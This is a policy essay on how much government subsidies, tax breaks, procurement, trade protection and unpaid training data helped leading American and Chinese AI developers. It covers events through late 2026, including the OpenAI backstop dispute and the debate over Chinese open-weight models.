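The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in grants for chip production in the United States. The four largest awards, to Intel, the Taiwanese company TSMC, Micron and Samsung, came to about $25 billion. None went to a leading AI developer. In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in Intel in exchange for grants it had not yet paid out, which is close to what Mazzucato recommends.

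These grants came too late to explain why OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lead. While those companies were building their lead, TSMC made Nvidia's best AI chips in Taiwan. Its subsidised factory in Arizona produced its first wafer of Nvidia's then-leading AI chips only in October 2025. The grants may make future supplies safer for anyone who can buy from Nvidia.

The same act created a tax credit for chip factories. Congress's 2025 tax law raised the credit from 25% of the investment to 35%, the figure given in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). A company that spends $20 billion on a qualifying factory gets $7 billion back if it starts building by the end of 2026.

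On October 27, 2025, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked the White House to work with Congress on extending the credit to AI data centres, AI server makers, and suppliers of grid equipment such as transformers. He pointed out that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States. He also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, and a national stockpile of copper and other materials.

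The letter does not estimate the cost of the wider credit, but it does include OpenAI's plans for Stargate, its data-centre programme, which involve over $400 billion of investment in three years. A 35% credit on all of that would come to $140 billion, more than three times the grants in the CHIPS Act. The real figure would be lower, because land and some other costs would not qualify, but it would still be by far the largest subsidy that any leading developer has sought. Bloomberg's commentary *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* argues for tying any such credit to clear and measurable public benefits, much as South Korea tied its help to exports. Lehane's letter proposed no such condition for the credit.

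### The "backstop"

Nine days after Lehane's letter, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, caused a much bigger controversy by talking about government guarantees. A guarantee, or backstop, is a promise to repay the lenders if the borrower cannot. If a company without a good credit rating wanted to borrow $10 billion, lenders might charge it 9% a year. If the US Treasury guaranteed the loan, they might accept 5% because they could rely on the Treasury's credit, which would save the company $400 million a year. The government spends nothing unless the company defaults, and then it may owe the whole sum.

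Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'* describes the exchange, from an interview with *The Wall Street Journal*. Friar said that a guarantee would cut the cost of financing and let OpenAI borrow more against the same equipment. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly". Later that day she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point", which was that government and industry both had to help build industrial capacity.

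Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that governments "should not pick winners or losers", as Dataconomy (2025) reported. OpenAI had discussed federal loan guarantees for chip factories but had not formally applied for any, according to Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025). Trump administration officials then told Bloomberg that a backstop for AI companies was not being considered.

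In a letter of November 18, Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately tying itself to the government and the wider economy so that taxpayers would have to rescue it (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She noted that the company had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, and said it had asked for loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act that could support its data centres.

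Altman was right that OpenAI had not used Lehane's letter to ask for guarantees on data centres. Lehane asked for loans and guarantees for manufacturers of products such as transformers and electrical steel, so Warren overstated that part. But he also asked for a tax credit on data centres, which would cost the public money too and is hard to reconcile with Altman's view that governments should not pick winners. Friar's explanation is the weakest of the three, because the interviewer had asked her directly what she meant.

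Altman did offer an alternative that Mazzucato might like. He suggested that governments could build and own AI infrastructure, with cheap public loans if necessary, as long as the gains stayed public (The Decoder, 2025).

OpenAI later got a backstop from Nvidia. In August 2026 it took a 20-year lease on a 10-gigawatt data-centre campus in southern Ohio, which SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*), so lenders preferred to rely on Nvidia's. Nvidia is supporting the first 4.25 gigawatts and will reportedly cover up to $105 billion in losses if SB Energy has to sell the site (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). OpenAI therefore did not need a federal guarantee to start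 its largest project. Nvidia has a reason to take the risk, since the campus will run only on its hardware. If the project fails, both companies will be in trouble at once, which is when Warren expects them to ask for public money.

### Federal land and power

The Ohio campus does get a lot of state help of another kind. Part of it stands on federal land where the government enriched uranium during the Cold War and which it had already spent billions of dollars decontaminating, according to Reuters' *Japan’s SoftBank and AEP strike public-private deal for Ohio natural gas power* (2026). The Department of Energy leases the land to an affiliate of SB Energy (Department of Energy, 2026). Japan is putting up $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts of gas power there as part of its trade deal with the United States.

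SB Energy has promised to cover $4.2 billion of new power lines and the cost of faster cleanup. The department's fact sheet gives no rent for the land, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of a subsidy the lease contains. The power may be worth more than the land, since AI companies are short of both chips and electricity. *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, 2026) reported that the US government controls the power and that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was helping to decide who would get it. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also spoken to Lutnick about the site. When an official allocates something scarce, the winner gains an advantage that does not appear in any budget, and a small company is unlikely to get a meeting with that official.

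Local government is also helping. In November 2026 Pike County (2026) published proposed terms that would exempt each of up to 17 buildings from property tax for 15 years. In return the company would pay $1.5 billion over the period, or about $100 million a year. That annual payment equals a 1% tax on $10 billion of buildings, and these buildings will probably cost many times more. The county also proposed separate payments tied to sales-tax exemptions, and was still taking public comments.

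The first 800 megawatts in Ohio are due in 2028, so the project did not contribute to OpenAI's rise. Other federal sites are at an earlier stage. The Energy Department listed 16 possible locations in April 2025, chose four, and invited companies to propose data centres. It picked the contractor Amentum for negotiations over one of the four, Savannah River in South Carolina, but this was not yet a lease, according to the department's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project*. Anyone could apply, but an applicant needed the money to build a data centre and probably a power station.

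The government also lends to the industry's suppliers. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to Constellation, a power company, to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. Constellation has to repay the loan, so the subsidy is only the interest it saves by borrowing from the government instead of a bank.

Congress may go further with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November 2026 and that would speed up the building of data centres and energy projects. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, call it a covert bailout, the law professor Cheryl Block's term for help that comes as looser rules, tax relief or shelter from competition instead of cash. Their other examples include a decision by the Securities and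 Exchange Commission to exempt some data-centre debt from its rules, which makes the debt easier to sell. The label seems too strong for a permitting law, since quicker permits also help companies in no danger of failing. But Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer are right that a government can lower an industry's costs a lot without spending anything.

### State tax exemptions for data centres

State governments probably give the leaders more direct help than Washington does, mainly by not charging sales tax on equipment. Servers and chips make up much of the cost of an AI data centre. At a 6% rate, an owner who buys $10 billion of them saves $600 million, and saves again when replacing them.

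Thirty-eight states offer tax incentives of this kind, as News From The States reported, and 14 do not disclose what they cost. Those that do report costs have usually been far too optimistic. These figures come from state estimates that Bloomberg Tax, AutoInformed, 1619 Education's *Texas Is Giving Data Centers More Than $1 Billion in Tax Breaks* (2026), and Schiller (2026), in *Ohio has bipartisan models for changing course on data center tax breaks*, reported:

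| State | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | about $100 million a year forecast | $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025 |
| Texas | $130 million forecast for 2025 | at least $3.1 billion over two years |
| Georgia | $10 million in 2020 | $2.5 billion forecast for fiscal 2026 |
| Ohio | not available | $2 billion in 2025, state and local |
| Illinois | $10 million at the start | $370 million four years later |

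Counting half of the Texas sum as one year's, these five states alone give up about $8 billion a year. The figures do not all cover the same years, and the exemptions apply to ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. Schiller names Amazon, Google and Meta among the recipients in Ohio. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, so any benefit reaches them through the prices their providers charge.

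Some economists would not call data centres' sales-tax exemptions a subsidy. The National Taxpayers Union, in *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026), argues that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax, and rightly, because taxing both a machine and what it produces makes the customer pay twice. Dan Diorio, who speaks for the data-centre industry, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that data centres deserve the same treatment as any other manufacturer.

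That is a fair argument for exempting servers in general, but not for the minimum size that so many of these exemptions set. In Virginia a company has generally had to invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs to qualify, and in Texas $200 million and 20 jobs. A start-up that buys a few racks of servers therefore pays a tax from which Google is exempt. Newcomers can get around this by renting space in a large data centre that qualifies, as many do anyway.

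The tax exemptions have had more effect on where companies build than on whether they build. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. The exemption therefore brought Virginia a lot of investment, but this is weak evidence that tax breaks created the industry, since much of that investment would have gone to Ohio or Texas instead. States that compete in this way give up tax revenue for investment that, collectively, they would mostly have received anyway.

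Losing the tax exemptions could raise the cost of a data centre by 7% or more, according to Collins (2026), in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*. A company racing to add capacity would probably pay that, and several states are now finding out whether companies will. Minnesota has cut its exemption back, and Ohio's governor has stopped granting new ones. Virginia kept its exemption in June 2026 but added a capped tax on the electricity that data centres use, according to Aton (2026), in *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. Local governments often gain more from the arrangement than states do. Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, expects $1.3 billion in tax from data centres this year, according to Sowers (2026), in *Virginia pushes back on data centers*.

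### Faster write-offs

Under the tax law that Trump signed in July 2025, a company can deduct the full cost of servers and other equipment in the year it starts using them, instead of spreading the cost over six tax years. The total deduction is the same either way, but the company gains by paying tax later. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, deducting $10 billion of servers saves $2.1 billion. On the normal schedule, the company deducts 20% of the price in the first year, then 32%, 19.2%, 11.52%, 11.52% and 5.76%. At a discount rate of 8%, the savings from that schedule are worth about $1.84 billion today. Deducting the full cost at once is therefore worth about $260 million more, or 2.6% of the price, which is less than half the value of a 6% sales-tax exemption.

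Any business can claim the write-off, but it needs taxable profits to use it straight away, and Google and Meta have plenty. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars when the law passed, so it could only carry the deductions forward or hope that the companies it rented data centres from would pass on some of their savings. A newcomer is in the same position. Congress had also allowed full write-offs from late 2017 to 2022, which helped the big cloud companies while they were building the data centres that OpenAI and others later rented.

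The 2025 law treats research differently, and newcomers gained a good deal from the change. From 2022, companies had to spread the cost of research in the United States, including programmers' salaries, over five years, and could deduct only 10% in the first year. A start-up that earned $5 million and spent all of it on programmers had no profit, but owed 21% tax as if it had made $4.5 million, or $945,000. The new law restored the immediate deduction and let small firms claim it for the earlier years.

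### The government as a customer

In the early 1960s the US government bought nearly all of the first integrated circuits, for missiles and spacecraft, and its orders gave chipmakers time to bring their prices down. No leading AI developer has depended on federal customers like this. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, and $200 million is 0.3% of that. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar for the first year, so the companies were subsidising the government in those deals.

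A government customer can also turn against a developer. In early 2026 the Pentagon moved to shut Anthropic out of defence work after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

xAI comes closest to an exception. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 with private money, but SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took it over in February 2026, and SpaceX might not have survived 2008 without a $1.6 billion contract from NASA. xAI has therefore ended up inside a company that public orders may have saved, even though those orders had nothing to do with AI.

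### What it comes to

| Kind of help | Who could get it | Size | Can newcomers still get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public research | Universities, then anyone who read the papers | No reliable total | Yes |
| Chip grants | Chip manufacturers | $39 billion | Mostly awarded already |
| Chip tax credit | Chip factories and makers of chip equipment | 35% of the investment | Only for factories begun by the end of 2026 |
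| State tax exemptions | Large data centres | About $8 billion a year in five states | Yes, if they build big or rent from someone who has |
| Faster write-offs | Any business | About 2.6% of the price of servers | Yes, but they need profits to use them at once |
| Defence contracts | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | Up to $200 million each | Possible, but agencies favour established suppliers |
| Federal land and power | Companies able to build very large sites | 10 gigawatts planned in Ohio | In principle |
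| Federal guarantees for data centres | Nobody | None | No |

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta told investors they would together spend well over $600 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and the equipment in them. If $400 billion of that bought equipment in the United States, the faster write-off was worth about $10 billion to them. Adding the state exemptions and the defence contracts gives roughly $19 billion, or about 3% of the spending. This rough estimate leaves out the 14 states that do not report their costs, most local tax breaks, and the value of federal land and power, so the true share is probably higher. Even if the share were twice as high, private companies would still be paying for more than nine-tenths of the spending.

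The companies that rent this equipment have also raised very large sums. Kahn reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. In November 2025, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, and it planned to spend $1.4 trillion. *The Wall Street Journal* later put its annual revenue at about $50 billion.

Mazzucato's critics are therefore right about the public money of the past few years. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would almost certainly have grown without the tax breaks, though a little more slowly and perhaps in different states. Most of the federal help dates from 2025 or later, when they were already ahead. The older publicly funded research cost far less, and the companies might not exist in their present form without it, but others could use it too.

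The leading American developers got most of their money from private investors and from profits on cloud computing, advertising and chips, so a government elsewhere that copied every current American subsidy would still not match most of that funding. Followers lack a capital market in which investors will risk hundreds of billions of dollars, and they would still lack one if the United States ended its subsidies.

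## Protection from competitors in the United States and China

Most of the subsidies described so far came too late to explain the American lead. Protection from foreign rivals could explain it instead, if OpenAI, Google and the others had it while they were growing.

### An open market before 2022

Before 2022 no trade barrier protected American AI. WTO members had agreed in 1998 not to charge duties on electronic transmissions, so an American company could have paid to use a Chinese or Canadian language model as freely as an American one. Few foreign companies had a model good enough to compete. The strongest foreign laboratory, DeepMind in London, had belonged to Google since 2014. When OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model in 2020, it sold to much of the world and had almost no foreign competition in the United States.

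The US government did shut foreign companies out of related markets. From 2019 it moved to keep Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment, out of American phone networks. No large American company made the main radio equipment, so Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland benefited most.

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Washington restricted sales of the best AI chips to China. The restrictions raised Chinese rivals' costs, but OpenAI had already trained the model behind ChatGPT by then. The Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* attributes the American lead to decades of light-touch policy. That is about right for foreign competition, though it leaves out research grants. American AI developers had an open market from the start, unlike Britain, which adopted free trade after more than a century of tariffs.

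### Government bans and procurement rules

Protection began when Chinese companies started to catch up. According to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), China's lag behind the United States shrank from as much as five years to a few months. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within days the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek and Texas banned it from state devices. Later that year Congress restricted it on federal and defence networks. These bans cost Chinese developers very little in sales, because the government is a small customer for AI.

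Newer proposals would go further. The China FIREWALL Act, a bill that Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota brought to the House on October 1, 2026, would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or American software built on them (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A section of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would place similar limits on the Pentagon, covering models from ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and any model substantially derived from theirs. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had only come out of the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*).

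Suppose a small company sells accounting software that runs on a Chinese open-weight model, and a tenth of its sales go to federal agencies. Under the FIREWALL Act it would have to give up those sales, keep two versions of the product, or switch models for all its customers. Many companies in this position would probably switch. Zhou expects this kind of effect among defence contractors and regulated industries. A procurement rule can therefore protect American AI developers in the private market too.

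Some in Congress see Chinese models as a repeat of Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through rural networks before Congress paid billions of dollars to remove it. The chairmen of two House committees make that comparison in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), published on November 20. The other sponsor, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models, and that the United States had no open-weight alternative that matched their price and performance. Its first recommendation, "Build the American Alternative", is about as close as Washington has come to an infant-industry argument for AI. The infant would be an American maker of open-weight models rather than Anthropic or OpenAI, which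 are already well established.

### Chip tariffs

Tariffs have mostly spared AI developers. On April 2, 2025, Donald Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, including 32% on Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips. The order exempted semiconductors, and nine days later the White House extended the exemption to servers and other computers. Trump set Taiwan's rate at 20% that August. Without the exemption, a company importing $10 billion of Taiwanese servers at that rate would have owed $2 billion, nearly eight times the value of the faster tax write-off on the same servers.

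In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow class of advanced AI chips, citing national security. It exempted chips for American data centres, start-ups and research in the United States, among other uses. It therefore fell mainly on chips that passed through the country on their way to buyers in China. Trump said that broader chip tariffs might follow, with relief for companies that invested in American production.

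Walpole let manufacturers import their materials cheaply, but he also put duties on foreign manufactures. American developers got cheap materials but no duties on foreign rivals' products. Under a 1996 WTO agreement, most large economies charge no duty on chips or computers, so the exemption left American data centres level with those abroad. Without it, the government's own tariff would have put them at a disadvantage. Newcomers in the United States could import on the same terms as Google.

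### The July 2026 dispute over open-weight models

The question of whether to protect the whole American market, and not just government use, came up after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. K3 was free to download and nearly matched the best American models. On July 17 Dean Ball posted a series of criticisms of open-weight models on X. Ball had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan and had joined OpenAI that month as its head of strategic futures.

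*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) discusses two claims by OpenAI's Dean Ball. Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that companies will not pay to train the next model if customers can get a similar one for free. He also thought that a world dominated by open-weight models would probably end in "full AI communism", with the state supplying AI as a public service. *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (Axios, 2026) reported his prediction that the Trump administration would settle on creating regulatory risk around the use of Chinese models.

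David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump AI adviser who still advised from outside, treated the prediction as an admission. On July 19 he asked whether Ball was arguing for regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the firms it governs, to benefit Ball's new employer. Sacks accused the top AI companies of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, called Ball a "village idiot" for saying that agencies had already sent a message to regulated companies by barring staff from using Chinese AI. Ball answered that he had not been proposing "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI", and OpenAI said that he did not speak for the company.

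Sacks read more into the post than it contained, since Ball had forecast a policy and did not ask for one. But Ball's argument about investment is an argument for protection, similar to the one people use to defend patents. A developer spends heavily on training before it earns anything, and has to recover the money by charging more than it costs to run the model. A rival that gives its weights away pushes the price down towards that running cost.

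Stout replies that free substitutes are little threat to the maker of the best model if customers still want it, and that if they don't, they have decided the extra quality isn't worth the price. The early evidence favours Stout, since Anthropic's $65 billion revenue rate dates from August 2026, the month after K3 came out, though one month is a short test.

K3's price advantage was also smaller than it looked. According to *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (Thompson, 2026), Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and $15 per million output tokens for K3, against $5 and $30 for OpenAI's Sol. A job with 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens would cost $0.60 on K3 and $1.10 on Sol. But K3 reportedly wrote far more tokens to reach an answer. If K3 wrote about 2.7 times as many output tokens as Sol, the job would cost the same on both.

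### What the companies said about a ban

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The Trump administration was then reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" but did show the need for a national framework. The spokesperson did not explain how the framework would work.

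Two days later, on July 24, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter against restricting open-weight models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure. Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed the letter and Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

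Amodei then said in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban. He called such bans protectionist and wrote that one would shield American companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". He argued that a ban would also do nothing about his main fears, because the Chinese army could use a secret model and criminals would not obey the law. He asked instead for tighter limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

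The record therefore does not support the charge that the leading labs publicly asked for a ban. By then Sacks was making a narrower complaint, about Anthropic. ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reported him as saying that calling Chinese models tainted by theft would scare American developers away from them, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". Whatever Anthropic's motive, the measures it prefers could well hurt Moonshot more than losing its American users would. The companies that signed the letter had interests too. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that more open models mean more customers for Nvidia's chips, and that OpenAI may not want officials deciding which models anyone can sell. The strictest federal measure of the summer hit a leading American developer,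 when the administration in effect forced Anthropic's two newest models off the market for a time in June.

A ban would also have raised costs for other American companies, and the newcomers most exposed to those costs were in San Francisco. Sacks cited Cursor, a coding company, and Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, both of which had built on an earlier Kimi model. Investors and founders told Axios, in *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026), that they feared a ban would give more power to Anthropic and OpenAI.

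A ban on Chinese models would also have been hard to enforce. The Entity List, a US blacklist, restricts what Americans may export to a company but does not stop them from downloading its files. The emergency-powers law that presidents use for sanctions exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of Trump's 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout adds that a dumping case, the usual complaint against goods sold below cost, would need a theory of how Moonshot could later recover its losses. The House Homeland Security Committee's finding that China's developers had begun to make money from the dependence their free models created could support such a theory. By mid-October, according to Zhou, Washington had neither banned Chinese models generally nor put their makers on the Entity List over distillation.

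### China's closed market

China is closer to the pattern Chang describes. Beijing blocked Facebook in 2009, and Google moved its search engine out of mainland China in 2010 after refusing to keep censoring it. Foreign cloud companies have to work through Chinese partners, so Amazon and Microsoft could not open data centres and compete with Alibaba's cloud business on their own. Alibaba had won its first market without such protection. eBay was free to compete in China but had lost to Alibaba's Taobao by 2006.

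Since August 15, 2023, anyone who offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. Under the technical standard that followed, a developer tests its model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Apple offers ChatGPT on iPhones elsewhere, but Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025 that Apple had chosen Alibaba's models for China.

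The rules slowed Chinese companies as well. Baidu showed its chatbot to the press in March 2023 and could not open it to the general public until the end of August.

American companies also kept their products out of China. OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, and in July 2024 it cut off Chinese developers who had been using its models through its API. Alibaba, Baidu and others promptly offered those customers cheap ways to switch. Napoleon's blockade similarly shielded cotton spinners in northern France from British competition. Because OpenAI's own policy also kept it out of China, it is hard to say how many customers Beijing's rules kept for Chinese chatbots.

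Foreign knowledge still reached Chinese developers, who read published research and adapted Meta's open-weight Llama models. They also competed hard with each other. In May 2024, after DeepSeek had started a price war, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97%. Chinese AI therefore had both the domestic competition and the openness to foreign methods that Irwin thought mattered more to American growth than the tariffs did.

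### How much the developers relied on the state

China's government published a national AI plan in 2017 that aimed to lead the world by 2030. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, described an approach covering everything from chips to finished applications. Most of the money has gone to chips. The state's main chip fund, the "Big Fund", raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or about $95 billion in all. That is far more than the $39 billion in grants under the American CHIPS Act, though the two are not directly comparable because the fund buys shares.

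DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot got little from that spending as they grew, because they trained mainly on Nvidia's chips. According to the White House, even K3 relied on Nvidia servers in Thailand. Beijing's effort to build a chip industry has sometimes worked against China's AI developers. In 2025 the government discouraged them from buying some Nvidia chips so that they would buy Chinese ones.

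China's direct help for AI companies is more recent. In January 2025 the Big Fund's managers and a partner set up a 60-billion-yuan fund for AI, worth about $8 billion. Shanghai offered 600 million yuan in vouchers for computing time that July, and several provinces cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips.

DeepSeek had already released R1 by then. High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou, founded the company in 2023 and funded it. The fund had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the American export controls began. Moonshot, also founded in 2023, got much of its early money from Alibaba, which paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of the company. Alibaba's investment looks a lot like Microsoft's in OpenAI. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot publishes accounts that would show what local governments gave it.

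Alibaba had more help, and had it earlier. In the 2010s some of its main subsidiaries paid 10% tax on their profits instead of the standard 25% because they counted as important software companies. But the state also fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in 2021 for abusing its market position. In February 2025 Alibaba said it would spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than six times the size of the new national fund. Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, is the clearest case of a developer that depended on public investors. It raised about 1.8 billion yuan from funds linked to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu in March 2025 alone.

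The House Homeland Security Committee describes China's open-weight strategy as backed by state policy and capital. That is a fair description of the industry as a whole, but for DeepSeek and Moonshot, protection from foreign rivals and the wealth of companies that grew in a partly closed market probably mattered more than state money.

### Protection before and after the lead

| Date | Measure | Who gained | Their position at the time |
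|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | Facebook and Google search leave China | Tencent, Baidu | Far behind American rivals |
| 2014 | China's first Big Fund | Chinese chipmakers | Far behind |
| 2023 | Chinese approval rules for chatbots | Chinese AI developers | Well behind OpenAI |
| 2025 | First US government bans on DeepSeek | American AI developers | Ahead |
| October 2026 | Proposed bans on software built on Chinese models | American AI developers | Ahead by months |

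In the pattern Chang describes, a country protects its industries while they are growing, and only the Chinese measures fit this. The American measures are closer to what Chang calls "geriatric" protection, and no one can claim that American developers used them to grow. A ban on Chinese models in American offices also does not stop Beijing from protecting its own developers.

It is harder to show that protection made China's developers good. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues recall in *Beyond DeepSeek* that when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not come from China, five years after the government's plan. By then the market had been partly closed for more than a decade. Russia has a home-grown search company, a large state bank that builds language models and no official access to ChatGPT, yet it is far from the frontier. Irwin made the same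 objection to Chang using other countries. France, where American chatbots are freely on sale, has produced Mistral, a serious developer but well behind the Chinese leaders. China also has more engineers than either country, a huge home market and several internet companies rich enough to lose money on AI for years. A closed market helped create some of those companies, but Russia's experience suggests it would not have been enough without these other advantages.

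## Training on other people's work

Developers in both countries trained their models mostly on other people's text, pictures and code, and for years they paid almost none of those people. If that counts as help, it came before the tax breaks, and OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly have started without it. Newcomers can collect this material less freely, because many sites that once let anyone copy them now block crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) or charge for access.

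### Where the data came from

In 2020, OpenAI published a list of the data it used to train GPT-3, a practice leading developers have since stopped. About 410 billion of the 499 billion tokens came from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied large parts of the web since 2008 and gives the copies away. Another 19 billion came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 3 billion from Wikipedia. The remaining 67 billion came from two book collections, which OpenAI identified only as Books1 and Books2. Authors who later sued OpenAI say these came from pirate libraries, websites that distribute books without permission. OpenAI deleted both collections in 2022.

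Court rulings describe how Anthropic and Meta obtained books. Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 it began buying printed books in bulk, many second-hand, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. Meta talked to publishers about licences, then gave up and took books from pirate libraries. Followers used pirated books too. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in a 2024 paper that they had used about a million e-books from Anna's Archive, one of the libraries Meta used.

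Google, Meta and xAI also have platforms of their own. Google can train on YouTube videos, Meta on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and xAI on posts from X, which belongs to the same group. OpenAI has no such platform. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos, although YouTube's terms forbid that kind of copying.

### The case for calling it a subsidy

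If a government let carmakers take steel without paying, it would be subsidising them, even though the steelmakers bore the cost. By the same reasoning, a legal rule that lets a developer copy a novel without paying is a subsidy from novelists.

The usual reply is that anyone may learn from published work. Copyright protects an author's wording, but readers do not owe authors for the facts, ideas or style in a book, so authors have not lost a fee they were entitled to. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft make this defence in court, saying that their models "learn" from works and do not reproduce them. Alsup compared authors' fear of competition from AI to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many rival books. Another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, thought this a poor comparison because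 a schoolchild cannot quickly produce countless competing works.

The reply is right about facts and style but weaker about the copies themselves. A student usually reads a book that somebody bought, whereas nobody had paid for Anthropic's seven million copies. But buying each book would have cost far less than licensing it for training, so the size of any subsidy depends on whether developers owed authors more than the cover price.

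Until 1891 the United States gave foreign authors no copyright, and its publishers reprinted British novels without paying for them. American printers and readers gained at British writers' expense, through the kind of copying that Chang thinks developing countries should still be free to do. By that standard, free training data was also state help, because governments chose not to enforce a rule against it or never wrote one, though this help was not limited to American developers.

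### American courts

US law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Congress has not said how this applies to AI training, so the courts are deciding case by case. *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026), from the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, put the number of suits at 128 in July.

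In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, brought by the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors, Alsup ruled in June 2025 that it was fair use to train on books and to scan books Anthropic had bought, but not to keep a permanent library of pirated ones. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant copies deliberately, so a trial could have ruined the company. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A judge approved the deal on July 20, 2026, by which time authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of the 482,000 books it covers, at roughly $3,000 each, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement covers fewer books than Anthropic downloaded, partly because many files were duplicates and many books had no timely US copyright registration. It pays for past copying and gives Anthropic no licence for the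 future. Alsup's ruling does not bind other judges.

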